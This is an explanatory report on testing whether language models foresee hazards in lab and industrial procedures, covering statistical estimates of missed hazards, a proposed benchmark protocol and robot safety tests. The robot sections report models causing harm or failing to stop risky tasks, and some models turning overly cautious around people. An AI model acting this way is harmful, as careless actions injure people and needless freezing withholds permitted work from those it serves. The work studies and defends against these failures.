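The number of hazards in each procedure also matters. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested how well models find security flaws in computer programs. Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of the flaws when a C file had one, but only 39% when it had nine. Nearly everything it reported was correct, so its precision did not reveal how many flaws it missed. Newer models probably do better, and the results may not carry over to laboratory procedures. Still, a test that plants one hazard in each procedure could make a model look much more thorough than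 it would be on real work.

### Keeping the test separate from the training data

High recall is weak evidence that a model can anticipate hazards if it has already read about the accidents in the test. How researchers should separate training data from test data depends on what they want to know. The same is true of separating the search collection from the test data when the model uses retrieval.

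| Separation | Rule | What a good score suggests | What can still leak through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Assign each report by lot | The model can handle more of the same | Another account of the same accident |
| By date | Train on older accidents and test on newer ones | It can handle later accidents | Familiar mechanisms and early news coverage |
| By site | Keep everything from one site or company on one side | It does not depend on one workplace's equipment or wording | The same mechanism at another site |
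| By mechanism | Keep all accidents with the same mechanism on one side | It can find a hazard without a matching case | Whatever it read in pretraining |

Randomly assigning documents to the training and test sets is the weakest way to separate them. The Hawaii explosion appears in the investigators' report, the fire department's findings and an engineering bulletin, among others, so the report can easily end up in the training set and the bulletin in the test set. Researchers should at least keep all accounts of an accident in the same set.

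Report dates can also be misleading, because a report may come out years after the accident. The fourth volume of the CSB's *Incident Reports* (2026) is dated February 18, 2026, but it opens with an explosion at a steel mill in Indiana on July 16, 2020. Six of its 13 events happened before 2023, and the latest was in May 2025. A model with training data up to December 2025 could have been trained on news reports about every accident in the volume, though not on the volume itself. The same caution applies to HypoArena, which took its safety cases from reports released in 2025 or later.

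Early news stories often leave out the cause of an accident, which limits how much they weaken a test of diagnosis. They weaken a test of foresight more, because remembering that something exploded at this kind of plant is already a large part of the answer. The accident itself should therefore have happened after the training data ended for every model involved, including the one that searches the corpus.

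A recent accident can have an old mechanism. The CSB volume describes a worker in California who cut into a pipe that still contained gasoline, a worker in Virginia who took apart a pump's pressure-relief device while the line was under pressure, and a worker in Louisiana who disconnected a hose full of steam and hot water. The companies, equipment and dates differ, but each worker opened something that was not empty or properly isolated. Only a split by mechanism would reliably keep all three accidents in the same set, because a split by date or site could put two in training and one in the test.

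That requires someone to decide which mechanisms are the same, and most existing categories are too broad. *From Reports to Insights* (Al-Douri, Farmer and colleagues, 2026) sorted 81 earlier CSB incidents by 18 contributing factors. In 52 of them, the primary factor was equipment condition, human and organisational factors, or operating procedures. A corroded furnace and a valve stuck open would both count as equipment condition, although their mechanisms have little in common. Holding out that whole category would remove 22 incidents from training, many of them unrelated to the one in the test.

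Separating cases by mechanism also changes what the test measures. If researchers remove every case of static ignition from the corpus, a search for static ignition will return no cases. The test then shows whether accident records make a model a better reviewer in general. To measure transfer between workplaces, researchers need to remove the test accident but keep cases of the same mechanism from other workplaces.

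Neither method can remove anything from a model's pretraining. *ChEmREF* (2025), a test of knowledge for chemical emergencies, searched several open collections of training text for exact copies of its multiple-choice questions and found none. This check is sensible, but it would miss a reworded question or a news story about the same event, and it can't cover the private training data of the leading companies. The most practical protection is to compare a model with and without the corpus, since anything it learned in pretraining is available in both conditions.

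### Estimating what nobody found

The measures above require a complete list of hazards, which nobody has for a real procedure. Statisticians have ways to estimate how much is missing from an incomplete list. These methods are useful and take little effort, but all of them can make a list seem more complete than it is.

Capture-recapture, which biologists use to count animals, works from the overlap between two searches. Suppose one reviewer finds 30 hazards in a procedure, another finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 18 of the first reviewer's 30, or 60%. If the second reviewer was equally likely to find the hazards that the first one missed, then 24 is 60% of the total, and the total is 40. In general,

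estimated total = (found by the first × found by the second) ÷ found by both.

Together the reviewers found 36 different hazards (30 + 24 − 18), an estimated 90% of the total, and missed an estimated four. This estimate assumes that the reviewers worked independently, all hazards were equally easy to find, every item was a real hazard, and somebody matched the two lists correctly.

*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) applied the method to a London service that monitors patients on the blood thinner warfarin. Two groups of five staff reviewed the same work on the same day. One spent two hours on a structured series of "what if" questions and listed 61 risks. The other spent six hours examining how each step could fail and listed 72. Together, the groups found roughly 110 of an estimated 190 risks.

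The two researchers who matched the lists agreed only moderately at first (a kappa of 0.48), and they ended up counting partial matches as half. If they had counted these as full matches, the same formula would have given about 150 risks, and if they had ignored them, about 260. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes the equivalent error in ecology, where mistakes in reading animals' DNA create "ghost" animals that nobody recaptures, which makes the population look too large.

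The warfarin study also shows why 190 may be too low. Neither group mentioned hygiene or needle injuries, although the service takes blood samples. Neither list included patients' understanding of their treatment, which earlier work had identified as a central safety issue. One group raised it but set it aside because it did not fit the format. Both groups worked from the same diagram of the service, so they tended to overlook the same things, which capture-recapture cannot detect.

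The next table uses invented figures to show how large the error can be. In each row, the procedure has 40 hazards and each reviewer finds 24 of them. The first two rows use the overlap expected on average.

| Reviewers | Found by both | Estimated total | Apparent coverage | True coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, with all hazards equally hard to find | 14.4 | 40 | 84% | 84% |
| Independent, with 20 obvious hazards and 20 that each reviewer has a 20% chance of finding | 20.8 | 27.7 | 98% | 68% |
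| Two copies of one model | 22 | 26.2 | 99% | 65% |

Two copies of a model mostly find the same hazards, so the large overlap makes it look as if few are left to find. The middle row is more worrying because the reviewers are independent, yet they still agree on the obvious hazards and miss most of the others, the ones a hazard review most needs to catch.

Using models from different companies helps less than one would hope. They train on much of the same public text, so a mechanism that people have rarely written about is likely to be unfamiliar to all of them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Kohli converted the overlap into a number of independent votes:

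effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.2. The questions had nothing to do with hazards, and people disagreed about many of them, so some of the shared "errors" may have been defensible readings. But the result is a good reason not to treat agreement among several models as proof that a list is complete.

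A second reviewer is more useful if it is a different kind from the first. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) used capture-recapture to estimate how many actions by AI agents were missing from computer logs. With two logs that lost records in the same outages, the 95% interval contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs. When Theodoro added a record of the system's final state, which was incomplete for other reasons, the interval contained the true number in 269 runs. The equivalent for hazards would be to pair a model with an experienced technician, or a HAZOP with a walk through the workplace.

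The Good-Turing estimate, named after the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, needs only one collection of findings. It gives the chance that the next finding will be of a new type:

chance of a new type = types seen exactly once ÷ total findings.

If a safety office has 200 recorded findings and 30 of the types occur only once, the estimated chance that the next finding will be of a new type is 30/200, or 15%. Any of those 30 findings would have been new if it had been recorded last, and none of the other 170 would have been.

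The estimate applies to further findings from the same source, provided they arrive independently and the mix of work stays the same. It does not measure how many types remain unseen or how dangerous they are. It also depends on how finely people sort the findings. If they merge "static discharge in a gauge" and "spark from a motor" into "ignition", fewer types appear only once and the estimate falls, even though there is no new evidence. Repeated runs of a model have the same effect. If a second run returned the same 200 findings, every type would appear at least twice and the estimate would be zero.

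By the rule of three, a model that misses none of n hazards in independent trials could still have a true miss rate as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 60 trials, that is 5%. The reasoning is the same as for the ten safe fills of the Hawaii tank. A model with miss rate p catches all 60 hazards with probability (1 − p)^60, which falls to 5% when p is 4.9%.

Miss rates are therefore hard to measure for small classes. A model that found all five radiation hazards in a test like that of Uddin and colleagues could still miss up to 45% of them in general. (With so few trials, the exact formula is more accurate than 3/n.) To show a miss rate below 1%, the model would have to find every hazard in a set of about 300, which few organisations could collect for a rare class.

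The trials must also be independent, and repeated or reworded ones are not. If 60 procedures are ten versions each of six accidents, they are closer to six trials than to 60, and a perfect score on six trials still allows a miss rate as high as 39%. A finding in *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, was no longer statistically significant once the analysis stopped treating repeated runs as independent. Its p-value, the probability of a result at least that strong if there were no real effect, rose from 0.017 to 0.0625, above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

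### How much people foresee

A model with 60% recall seems less unsafe when compared with people. The construction workers found 43% of the hazards in their photographs. Uddin and colleagues cite other studies in which workers missed more than 40% of hazards in the United States, up to 57% in Australia and up to 33% in the United Kingdom. Real sites have more noise and movement than photographs do, but workers also know them better.

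Organised hazard studies do better, but they also miss many incidents. At the UK cancer centre, the team's list of possible failures covered 25 of the 38 lung radiotherapy incidents that staff reported over two years, or 66%. Gilmore and Rowbottom mention another radiotherapy study whose list covered 20 of 33. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, which looked at two hospital antibiotics, 13 of 22 reported incidents were of types that the teams had listed. Across the three studies, the lists covered 58 of 93 incidents, or 62%.

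These figures may overstate how well the teams anticipated incidents. The cancer service was already running, so some members could have remembered incidents when they made their list. On the other hand, most of the incidents they missed were minor, such as delays. In the antibiotics study, seven of the nine missed incidents involved doses that nobody gave. The radiotherapy team had listed errors in taking images, but not forgetting to take them. People seem to find it easier to imagine somebody doing a step wrongly than leaving it out, and a HAZOP's guide word "no" should help them think of omissions.

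I would be a mistake to assume the same percentage for chemical plants, where companies seldom publish their hazard studies.

The evidence that a hazard study can identify a hazard but misjudge its consequences comes from individual accidents. In November 2020, a gasifier at Eastman's plant in Tennessee lost its cooling water and caught fire. According to the CSB, Eastman's hazard study had considered a loss of water, but staff had wrongly concluded that it would shut the gasifier down automatically. *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses* (2009), which draws on CSB investigations, similarly distinguishes hazards that a study leaves undetected from those it leaves "unappreciated". Eastman's study would pass a test that only checked whether it mentioned "loss of cooling water", despite the wrong conclusion about the shutdown.

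Al-Douri and colleagues never classified a poor hazard study as the primary factor in an incident, only as a secondary one. This is weak evidence that the studies were good, because each incident could have only one primary factor and a short summary may not mention the hazard study at all.

*Assessing the completeness of safeguard identification* (2025) found that HAZOP teams' lists of existing safeguards varied significantly in completeness with the facilitator's experience, and tended to become more complete when teams repeated the study. One expert's list is therefore a poor measure of human performance, and a fair comparison needs several experts working on the same procedures as the model.

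### Hazards missing from the answer key

If teams miss a third or more of what later happens, an answer key written by a team will have gaps too. Some of these gaps are predictable. For example, a key based on a HAZOP will tend to omit accidents in which every part works as intended. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, sees this weakness in traditional methods generally. A model that foresaw such an accident would lose marks because the accident wasn't in the key.

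It is therefore better to have experts judge each extra hazard without knowing who or what suggested it, because counting every one as a false alarm is unfair and accepting every plausible one would reward long lists. *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* offers a model for this. When staff reported a supposedly new problem, a safety officer checked whether it was within the scope of the risk assessment and whether the list already contained it under another description.

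The experts could then ask whether the suggestion names a condition that the procedure allows, explains how that condition leads to harm, and is consistent with the physics. The explanation matters because vague entries are common even in professional studies. AIChE (2025) lists ten common misses, and the first is an entry that stops at "potential overpressurization". If the experts cannot decide without an experiment, they should record the suggestion as unresolved and exclude it from both recall and the false-alarm count.

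When the experts accept a suggested hazard that is missing from the key, the testers add it and rescore everyone. Suppose the key has 20 hazards. A model finds 12 of them and suggests eight others, of which the experts accept five. An engineer finds 15 and suggests nothing else. The engineer leads by 75% to 60% on the original key, but the model leads by 68% to 60% on the extended key of 25. Testers should publish both results, because the second depends on the experts' judgment and favours whoever made the most suggestions.

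Language models can help match answers to the key, but relying on them to judge whether a new hazard is real is risky. For *EngTrace* (2025), a test of engineering reasoning, researchers planted 60 conceptual errors, such as a misstated rule, in otherwise correct solutions. Four language models acting as judges marked at most about a third of them as errors. Human experts can be lenient too. Mixing some invented, impossible hazards into the list they judge and counting how many they accept would show how lenient they are.

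### A test protocol

The following test would measure whether accident records help a model find rare hazards in procedures that are new to it. It extends the matched transfer test from one mechanism to 60.

1. **Events.** Choose three rare classes, such as pressure, chemical and radiation hazards, and collect 20 events with different mechanisms in each. Unpublished near misses are best, if their owners agree. Otherwise, use accidents that happened after the training data ended for every model in the test.
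2. **Procedures.** For each event, prepare one procedure that contains the mechanism and a matching one that does not, which makes 120. Start from the original procedure where it exists, because a version written after the accident may draw attention to the fatal detail. Leave the ordinary hazards in both, so that the rare one has to compete with them.
3. **Rules.** Before anyone reviews a procedure, fix the classes, the severity weights and the standard for a correct answer. Allow ten ranked warnings per procedure.
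4. **Reviews.** Give the procedures to each of the reviewers in the table below. Start a new session for every procedure, and never show an expert both versions, since the difference would give away the answer.
5. **Grading.** Remove the reviewers' names and have experts who took no part in the reviews grade the warnings, including those absent from the key.

| Reviewer | Accident records available | Purpose |
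|---|---|---|
| Model | None | Shows what the model already knows |
| Model | A corpus without any account of the test accidents | Shows whether accident records help |
| Model | The same corpus, also without cases that share the procedure's mechanism | Shows whether the help comes from matching cases |
| Experts | Their usual references, but no language model | Shows how the model compares with current practice |
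| Fixed checklist | None | Shows how far the same ten warnings would get on every procedure |

Expert time is the main expense. The radiotherapy study took 29.5 hours of staff time for one process, and at that rate 120 procedures would take about 3,500 hours. If two experts worked separately and each spent an hour on every procedure, the total would be 240 hours. This is less thorough than a real HAZOP, so the results should be reported as an hour of expert review, not as the best that people can do.

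The results should give severity-weighted recall, as well as the recall and number of hazards for each class. They should also give false alarms per procedure, with separate figures for procedures that lack the mechanism. Each mechanism counts as one trial, no matter how many times the model runs. Even if the model misses none, its true miss rate could still be as high as 5% across all 60 mechanisms and 14% within a class of 20.

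Evaluators can judge whether the corpus helped by testing the same model on each mechanism with and without it. For example, the model might find 15 hazards with the corpus that it missed without it, and miss two that it found without it. If the corpus made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 400 tests. A split of five to two would occur almost half the time, so it would be no evidence of a benefit. The gain should also come without a clear rise in false alarms.

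Finally, the testers can compare the experts' lists with the model's to estimate how many hazards both missed, treating the estimate as a minimum. If a procedure is in use, they should also keep the lists and check them against the incidents and near misses that staff report over the next two years. These reports will be incomplete, but they provide the only answers in the test that nobody knew at the time of the reviews.

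## From naming a hazard to acting on it

A reviewer's job ends once the hazard is listed, but an agent that runs the equipment, or a person who reads the list, still has to act on it. That takes five steps: noticing the cue, linking it to a mechanism, judging how bad the harm could be, choosing an intervention in time, and checking that it worked.

People in the Hawaii laboratory noticed the crack and the burnt smell, but they took only the small vessel out of use, and nobody seems to have checked that it stayed that way. If an agent gets each of the five steps right 90% of the time, independently, it completes all five only 59% of the time (0.9^5). A high score on one step is therefore weak evidence that an agent will act safely.

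### Hospital records as robot tests

Google DeepMind built ASIMOV, a series of robot safety tests, partly from US hospital records. These records come from the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System, which collects roughly 500,000 injury reports a year from about 100 emergency departments. Each report has a short narrative, a diagnosis code and some details about the patient. Most describe everyday accidents such as falls, burns and poisonings, so the tests have little to do with laboratories or factories.

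*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar et al., 2025) introduced the first version of the test, in which a model had to decide whether an instruction was undesirable in a given situation. Some cases were very easy, such as telling someone who is slicing carrots on a mandoline to forget the guard. The researchers also had a model write safety rules from the same accident records, and they put these rules in the robot's prompt. With the best set of rules, the model agreed with human judgments 84.3% of the time, more often than with no rules or with human-written rules. However, the rules and the test came from the same process, so they may suit each other unusually well.

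The second version is harder. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) started from 2023 hospital narratives and rebalanced them so that common diagnoses did not dominate. In one narrative, a three-year-old boy had a pill in his mouth from his grandmother's pill case. A language model expands this into a scenario in which the boy is playing on the floor near his grandmother and has just taken the pill from the case. The model also writes an action for a robot, such as telling the grandmother at once. A critic model sends back drafts that stray from the record or propose an action that is too obviously safe or unsafe. Five people then answer the test questions, and the researchers drop scenarios on which the five disagree too much.

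The injury comes from the hospital record, but the language model makes up much of what led to it. The test therefore covers a realistic range of injuries, but the way the accidents happen may not be realistic.

The text part has 319 scenarios. For the video part, the researchers used Google's Veo 3 to generate clips of 5 to 10 seconds and kept 287, of which 193 show no realistic injury. The table gives the main results for the leading models as of September 2025.

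| What the model had to do | Format | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the most likely injury from four options | Text | 92.3% (average of three models) |
| Judge whether the risk is highly severe | Text | 88.7% (average of three models) |
| Say how an action would change the risk | Text | 74% (top models) |
| Rate the severity after the action | Text | 66% (top models) |
| Name the last moment to prevent the injury, to within half a second | Video | 56% of clips (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

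The models were much better at recognising a danger than at predicting how an action would affect it. Guessing doesn't explain the results, since always answering that the action changes nothing would score only 38%. Recognition was also worse from video than from text, by 27 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 for GPT-5. Smaller, faster models generally did worse than large ones, which is a problem because a robot often has no time to wait for a large model.

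Gemini 2.5 Pro's timing was off by 0.75 seconds on average, but an answer half a second early counts the same as one half a second late, although the late one would not have prevented the injury. The correct times are averages from five raters whose answers could have a standard deviation of almost a second, so each average has a standard error of up to about 0.45 seconds. The question of when someone "could have prevented the injury" is also asked in hindsight, whereas a robot has to decide before it knows whether there will be an injury.

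### What safety training changed

The third part of the test is about a robot's own limits. The model receives an image and a rule, such as a maximum load of 10 kilograms per arm, and has to point to the objects it may handle. Existing models broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of the main tests. More time to reason lowered the violation rate, especially for small models, but none got below 30%.

Jindal and colleagues then trained Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, the model that plans for Google's robots, on only 200 images with rules. The examples taught it to list every object and mark each as allowed or forbidden before answering. In a further round of training, it lost reward whenever it pointed at a forbidden object. The trained model broke fewer rules than any of the others, and its written reasoning was 50% shorter. It probably didn't improve by pointing at nothing, which would also break no rules,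 because the training had no significant effect on its pointing accuracy.

This is an impressive result for 200 examples, but none of them was an accident record, and they came from the same process as the test images. It shows that a model can learn to apply a stated limit. In Hawaii the limit was in the manufacturer's instructions for the tank, so such a model might have objected to the hydrogen if given those instructions. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) reports that the model was also better than its predecessor at recognising injury risks, predicting the effects of actions and timing interventions, but the two models differed in many other ways too.

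Its successor came out in July 2026. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the new model finds the key moment in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. These are ordinary tasks, so the error isn't comparable with the 0.75 seconds above. The model also halted a humanoid robot when a person came near and resumed work only once the area was clear, which is a simple case of checking that an intervention is still needed. It was less good at judging progress through a task, sorting video frames into the correct one of five stages 57.4% of the time.

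A new test, ASIMOV-Agentic, covers more of the path from knowledge to action. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), it measures whether a model refuses unsafe commands, can tell whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when unsure. In *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the official description of the model of that name, Google DeepMind still tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work, including anything in which a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone.

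### Plans for a real laboratory

Language-model agents already work with laboratory equipment. In 2023 Daniil Boiko and colleagues described Coscientist, a GPT-4 agent that planned chemical reactions and ran them on a liquid-handling robot, although a person still moved the plates between machines. A mistake by such an agent can break glassware or mix the wrong chemicals.

LabShield, a benchmark by Sun and colleagues, tests whether models can plan laboratory work safely. A robot with four cameras photographed 164 tasks at a workbench, a sink and a fume hood. The 32 models first answered multiple-choice questions about the scenes. In a second, "semi-open" version, they used set categories to identify what was unsafe and what could happen, rated the danger from 0 to 3, and wrote a plan. The tasks follow US workplace safety rules and do not come from accident reports.

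The models' scores fell by an average of 32.0 percentage points from the multiple-choice questions to the semi-open tasks. Some of the drop could come from the scoring, because the semi-open score averages ten measures, some of them very strict. But people who took both tests dropped by less than five points, from 92.0% to 87.3%, so most of the models' drop probably reflects worse performance. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 both scored 73.2% on the multiple-choice questions but 41.7% and 51.2% on the semi-open tasks, so the multiple-choice test alone would not have shown which was the safer planner.

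Two of the ten measures evaluate the plan. GPT-4o judges whether the plan is safe and workable (Plan Score) and whether it agrees with an expert's (Pass Rate). The last column below shows the share of high-risk tasks (level 2 or 3) that the model rated as less dangerous than they were.

| | Plan Score (%) | Pass Rate (%) | High-risk tasks underrated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88.4 | 85.4 | 5.5 |
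| GPT-5-mini | 88.5 | 45.7 | 14.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.6 | 50.0 | 32.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.3 | 41.5 | 26.5 |
| GPT-4o | 78.4 | 32.9 | 28.6 |

GPT-5-mini plans as well as people do by the Plan Score, but about half as well by the Pass Rate. Sun and colleagues think the judge is too generous, which is likely, but a plan can also differ from the expert's and still be safe. No robot carried out the plans, so we can't tell from this test which score is more accurate.

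At level 3, the most dangerous, the model should refuse the task, and GPT-4o did so 88.1% of the time. At level 2, where there is a less obvious warning sign such as broken glass or an unsealed bottle, the model should stop and alert someone. GPT-4o did that only 42.9% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 did it 53.6% of the time, partly because the models tended to overlook transparent glassware. The crack in the Hawaii vessel was a warning sign of this less obvious kind.

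### Current models with a robot arm

More recent models still cause harm when they control a robot directly. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao et al., 2026) tested six of them, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, on a robot arm in 92 simulated tasks and 13 physical ones. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into water, and GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip. In one simulated task, a user asks the robot to move a pan that is heating up, then to put it in their hands, so the robot has to remember that the pan is hot.

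The harm rates ranged from 9.06% to 76.92%, including potential harm such as moving a knife over someone's hand. The top figure equals 10 out of 13, so it probably comes from the small set of physical tasks. Even so, these are some of the best models available, and nearly all of them would surely have known that water can damage a phone. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes the same gap between knowledge and action in an earlier household test, in which even models that perceived hazards well refused almost none of the dangerous tasks.

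Zhu and colleagues added three checks, which they call gates. One reviews the user's request, another reviews each action before it happens, and the last reviews steps the robot can't undo, such as pouring or opening its gripper. At each gate, a separate model scores the proposal's safety from 0 to 1 and blocks it if the score is too low. GPT-6 Luna took about 20 seconds per check, and a task needed ten or more checks, so the researchers switched to a faster type of model that only returns scores.

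The gates reduced harm for all six models, and four systems caused no harm on the physical robot. There were only 13 physical tasks, however, so those four systems could still have a true harm rate of up to about 21% on similar tasks.

A robot can avoid causing harm by doing nothing, so Zhu and colleagues also measured how often the robot finished its task safely. They report that the gates largely preserved this rate. Some models were too cautious on the physical robot when people were present, although they had handled similar scenes smoothly in simulation. In *ROBOSHACKLES* (2026), safety training cut one robot model's rate of unsafe actions from 98.92% to 9.67%, but nearly any movement in a dangerous scene counted as unsafe, so a robot that always froze would have scored 0%.

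### When to stop

A gate needs a threshold, and decision theory offers a simple one. Let p be the probability of harm if the work continues, H the cost of the harm that stopping would prevent, and C the cost of stopping. Then stop when

p × H > C, or equivalently when p > C ÷ H.

The Hawaii explosion caused about $800,000 in damage. Suppose stopping to have somebody examine the tank would have cost $2,000 in lost time. The threshold is then 2,000 ÷ 800,000, or 0.25%. If we also count the researcher's injury, valued at $5 million purely for illustration, the threshold falls to about 0.03%.

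The ten safe fills are even less reassuring by this standard. Under the rule of three, the team would have needed about 1,200 fills without an explosion to show that the risk was below 0.25% per fill.

In practice nobody knows p. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 90% chance that the tank is fairly safe, with a 0.01% risk per fill, and a 10% chance that it is dangerous, with a 5% risk. The rule requires the average risk, which is 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 5%, or about 0.51%. This is above the threshold of 0.25%, so the agent should stop, even though the most likely value, 0.01%, is far below the threshold. Almost all of the average comes from the small chance that the tank is dangerous.

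Uncertainty also makes it worth paying for information. Suppose that a $300 test would reveal which kind of tank it is.

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Carry on | $4,072 |
| Stop | $2,000 |
| Test first, and stop only if the tank is dangerous | $572 |

An agent that can only continue or refuse would miss the best option here.

False alarms matter less when the harm is severe. The model in the earlier example flags 90% of flawed procedures and 5% of sound ones, and one procedure in 1,000 is flawed. If every flawed procedure would cause an $800,000 explosion, the chance of an explosion after a warning is only about 1.8%, but that is still seven times the threshold for stopping. Over 1,000 procedures, stopping at every warning would cost about $102,000 and prevent $720,000 of damage on average. If the harm were only $50,000, the threshold would be 4%, above the 1.8% risk, and stopping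 would not be worthwhile.

That calculation holds only if people keep responding to warnings. If so many false alarms led them to ignore nine warnings in ten, the net saving would fall from about $618,000 to $62,000. C should therefore include this loss as well as the time lost to false alarms.

The car industry study found that language models were bad at rating both how often a situation arises and how severe the harm would be, so they are poorly suited to supplying the numbers for the rule. The gates on the robot arm avoid this problem by using a score instead of a probability, with one threshold for each gate. But under the rule, the threshold should depend on the harm, so that a robot must be much more certain before moving a cleaver near a person's arm than before moving a cup of milk.

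Stopping can also be dangerous. A runaway reactor like the one at T2 makes its own heat, so an agent that shut everything down, including the cooling water, would make an explosion more likely. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that detecting a danger prevents harm only if a feasible intervention follows in time. For many procedures, people need to work out in advance how to stop safely.

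### What a model's draft does to the people who read it

Often the model only lists hazards and an engineer decides what to do about them. Siddique argues that this can produce a worse hazard analysis than the engineer would have produced alone. The "competence shadow" in the paper's title refers to the hazards that people fail to consider because they started from the model's draft.

Siddique gives each of four causes an illustrative size. The two mentioned earlier are the draft's categories, which leave 80% of the possible hazards within reach, and the work of checking it, which leaves 30% of the effort for finding new ones. Engineers also doubt themselves when they find something the model didn't, and keep only 70% of these findings. Finally, managers who see a draft appear in minutes cut the time for the analysis by 40%. Multiplying the four gives

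0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.10.

An engineer who would find 85% of the hazards alone finds only about 9% of those the model missed when working with it. If the model finds 65%, the two together find 65% + 9% of the remaining 35%, or 68%. By Siddique's formula, the model would have to find about 84% for the pair to match the engineer alone. The paper prints 74%, which seems to be a mistake.

Siddique's remedy is for the engineer to finish an analysis first and then ask the model for gaps. By the paper's figures, this finds 90% of the hazards, compared with 68% for the other arrangement. The two figures are not directly comparable because they assume different amounts of time. The 68% includes the 40% cut and the 90% does not, although Siddique says time pressure applies to both arrangements. The next table applies the same formulas to both with the same time assumption.

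| Arrangement | Full time | 40% less time | Full time, with a model that finds 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer alone | 85% | 51% | 85% |
| Model first, engineer reviews | 70% | 68% | 91% |
| Engineer first, model looks for gaps | 90% | 67% | 92% |

Going first helps the engineer a great deal with full time, but the advantage disappears with 40% less time. So the order of work matters only if managers also protect the time for it. The order matters much less if the model is very good, as the last column shows, and models have improved quickly.

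Siddique acknowledges that all of this depends on numbers nobody has measured in safety work. Some are probably too pessimistic. The formula assumes that an engineer with 30% of the time finds 30% as many hazards, but people tend to find the easy ones early, so the real loss should be smaller. The best evidence Siddique cites is a field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI help lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. That makes the effect plausible, but consultants aren't hazard analysts, and the experiment dates from 2023.

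Besides these figures, there are other reasons for people to analyse hazards before consulting a model. If an engineer saves their own list before anyone consults a model, the two lists stay separate, which a capture-recapture estimate of missed hazards requires. An outside assessor can also check the saved list, whereas a finished hazard table doesn't show whether the engineer thought hard about it or merely approved it.

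The model should not see the engineer's list too early either, since it may then follow the same categories. It can review the procedure in a fresh session and get the list only afterwards, to look for gaps. When a robot arm has to react within seconds, there is no time for a person to go first, so people have to do their analysis before the robot starts and decide which steps it must ask before taking.
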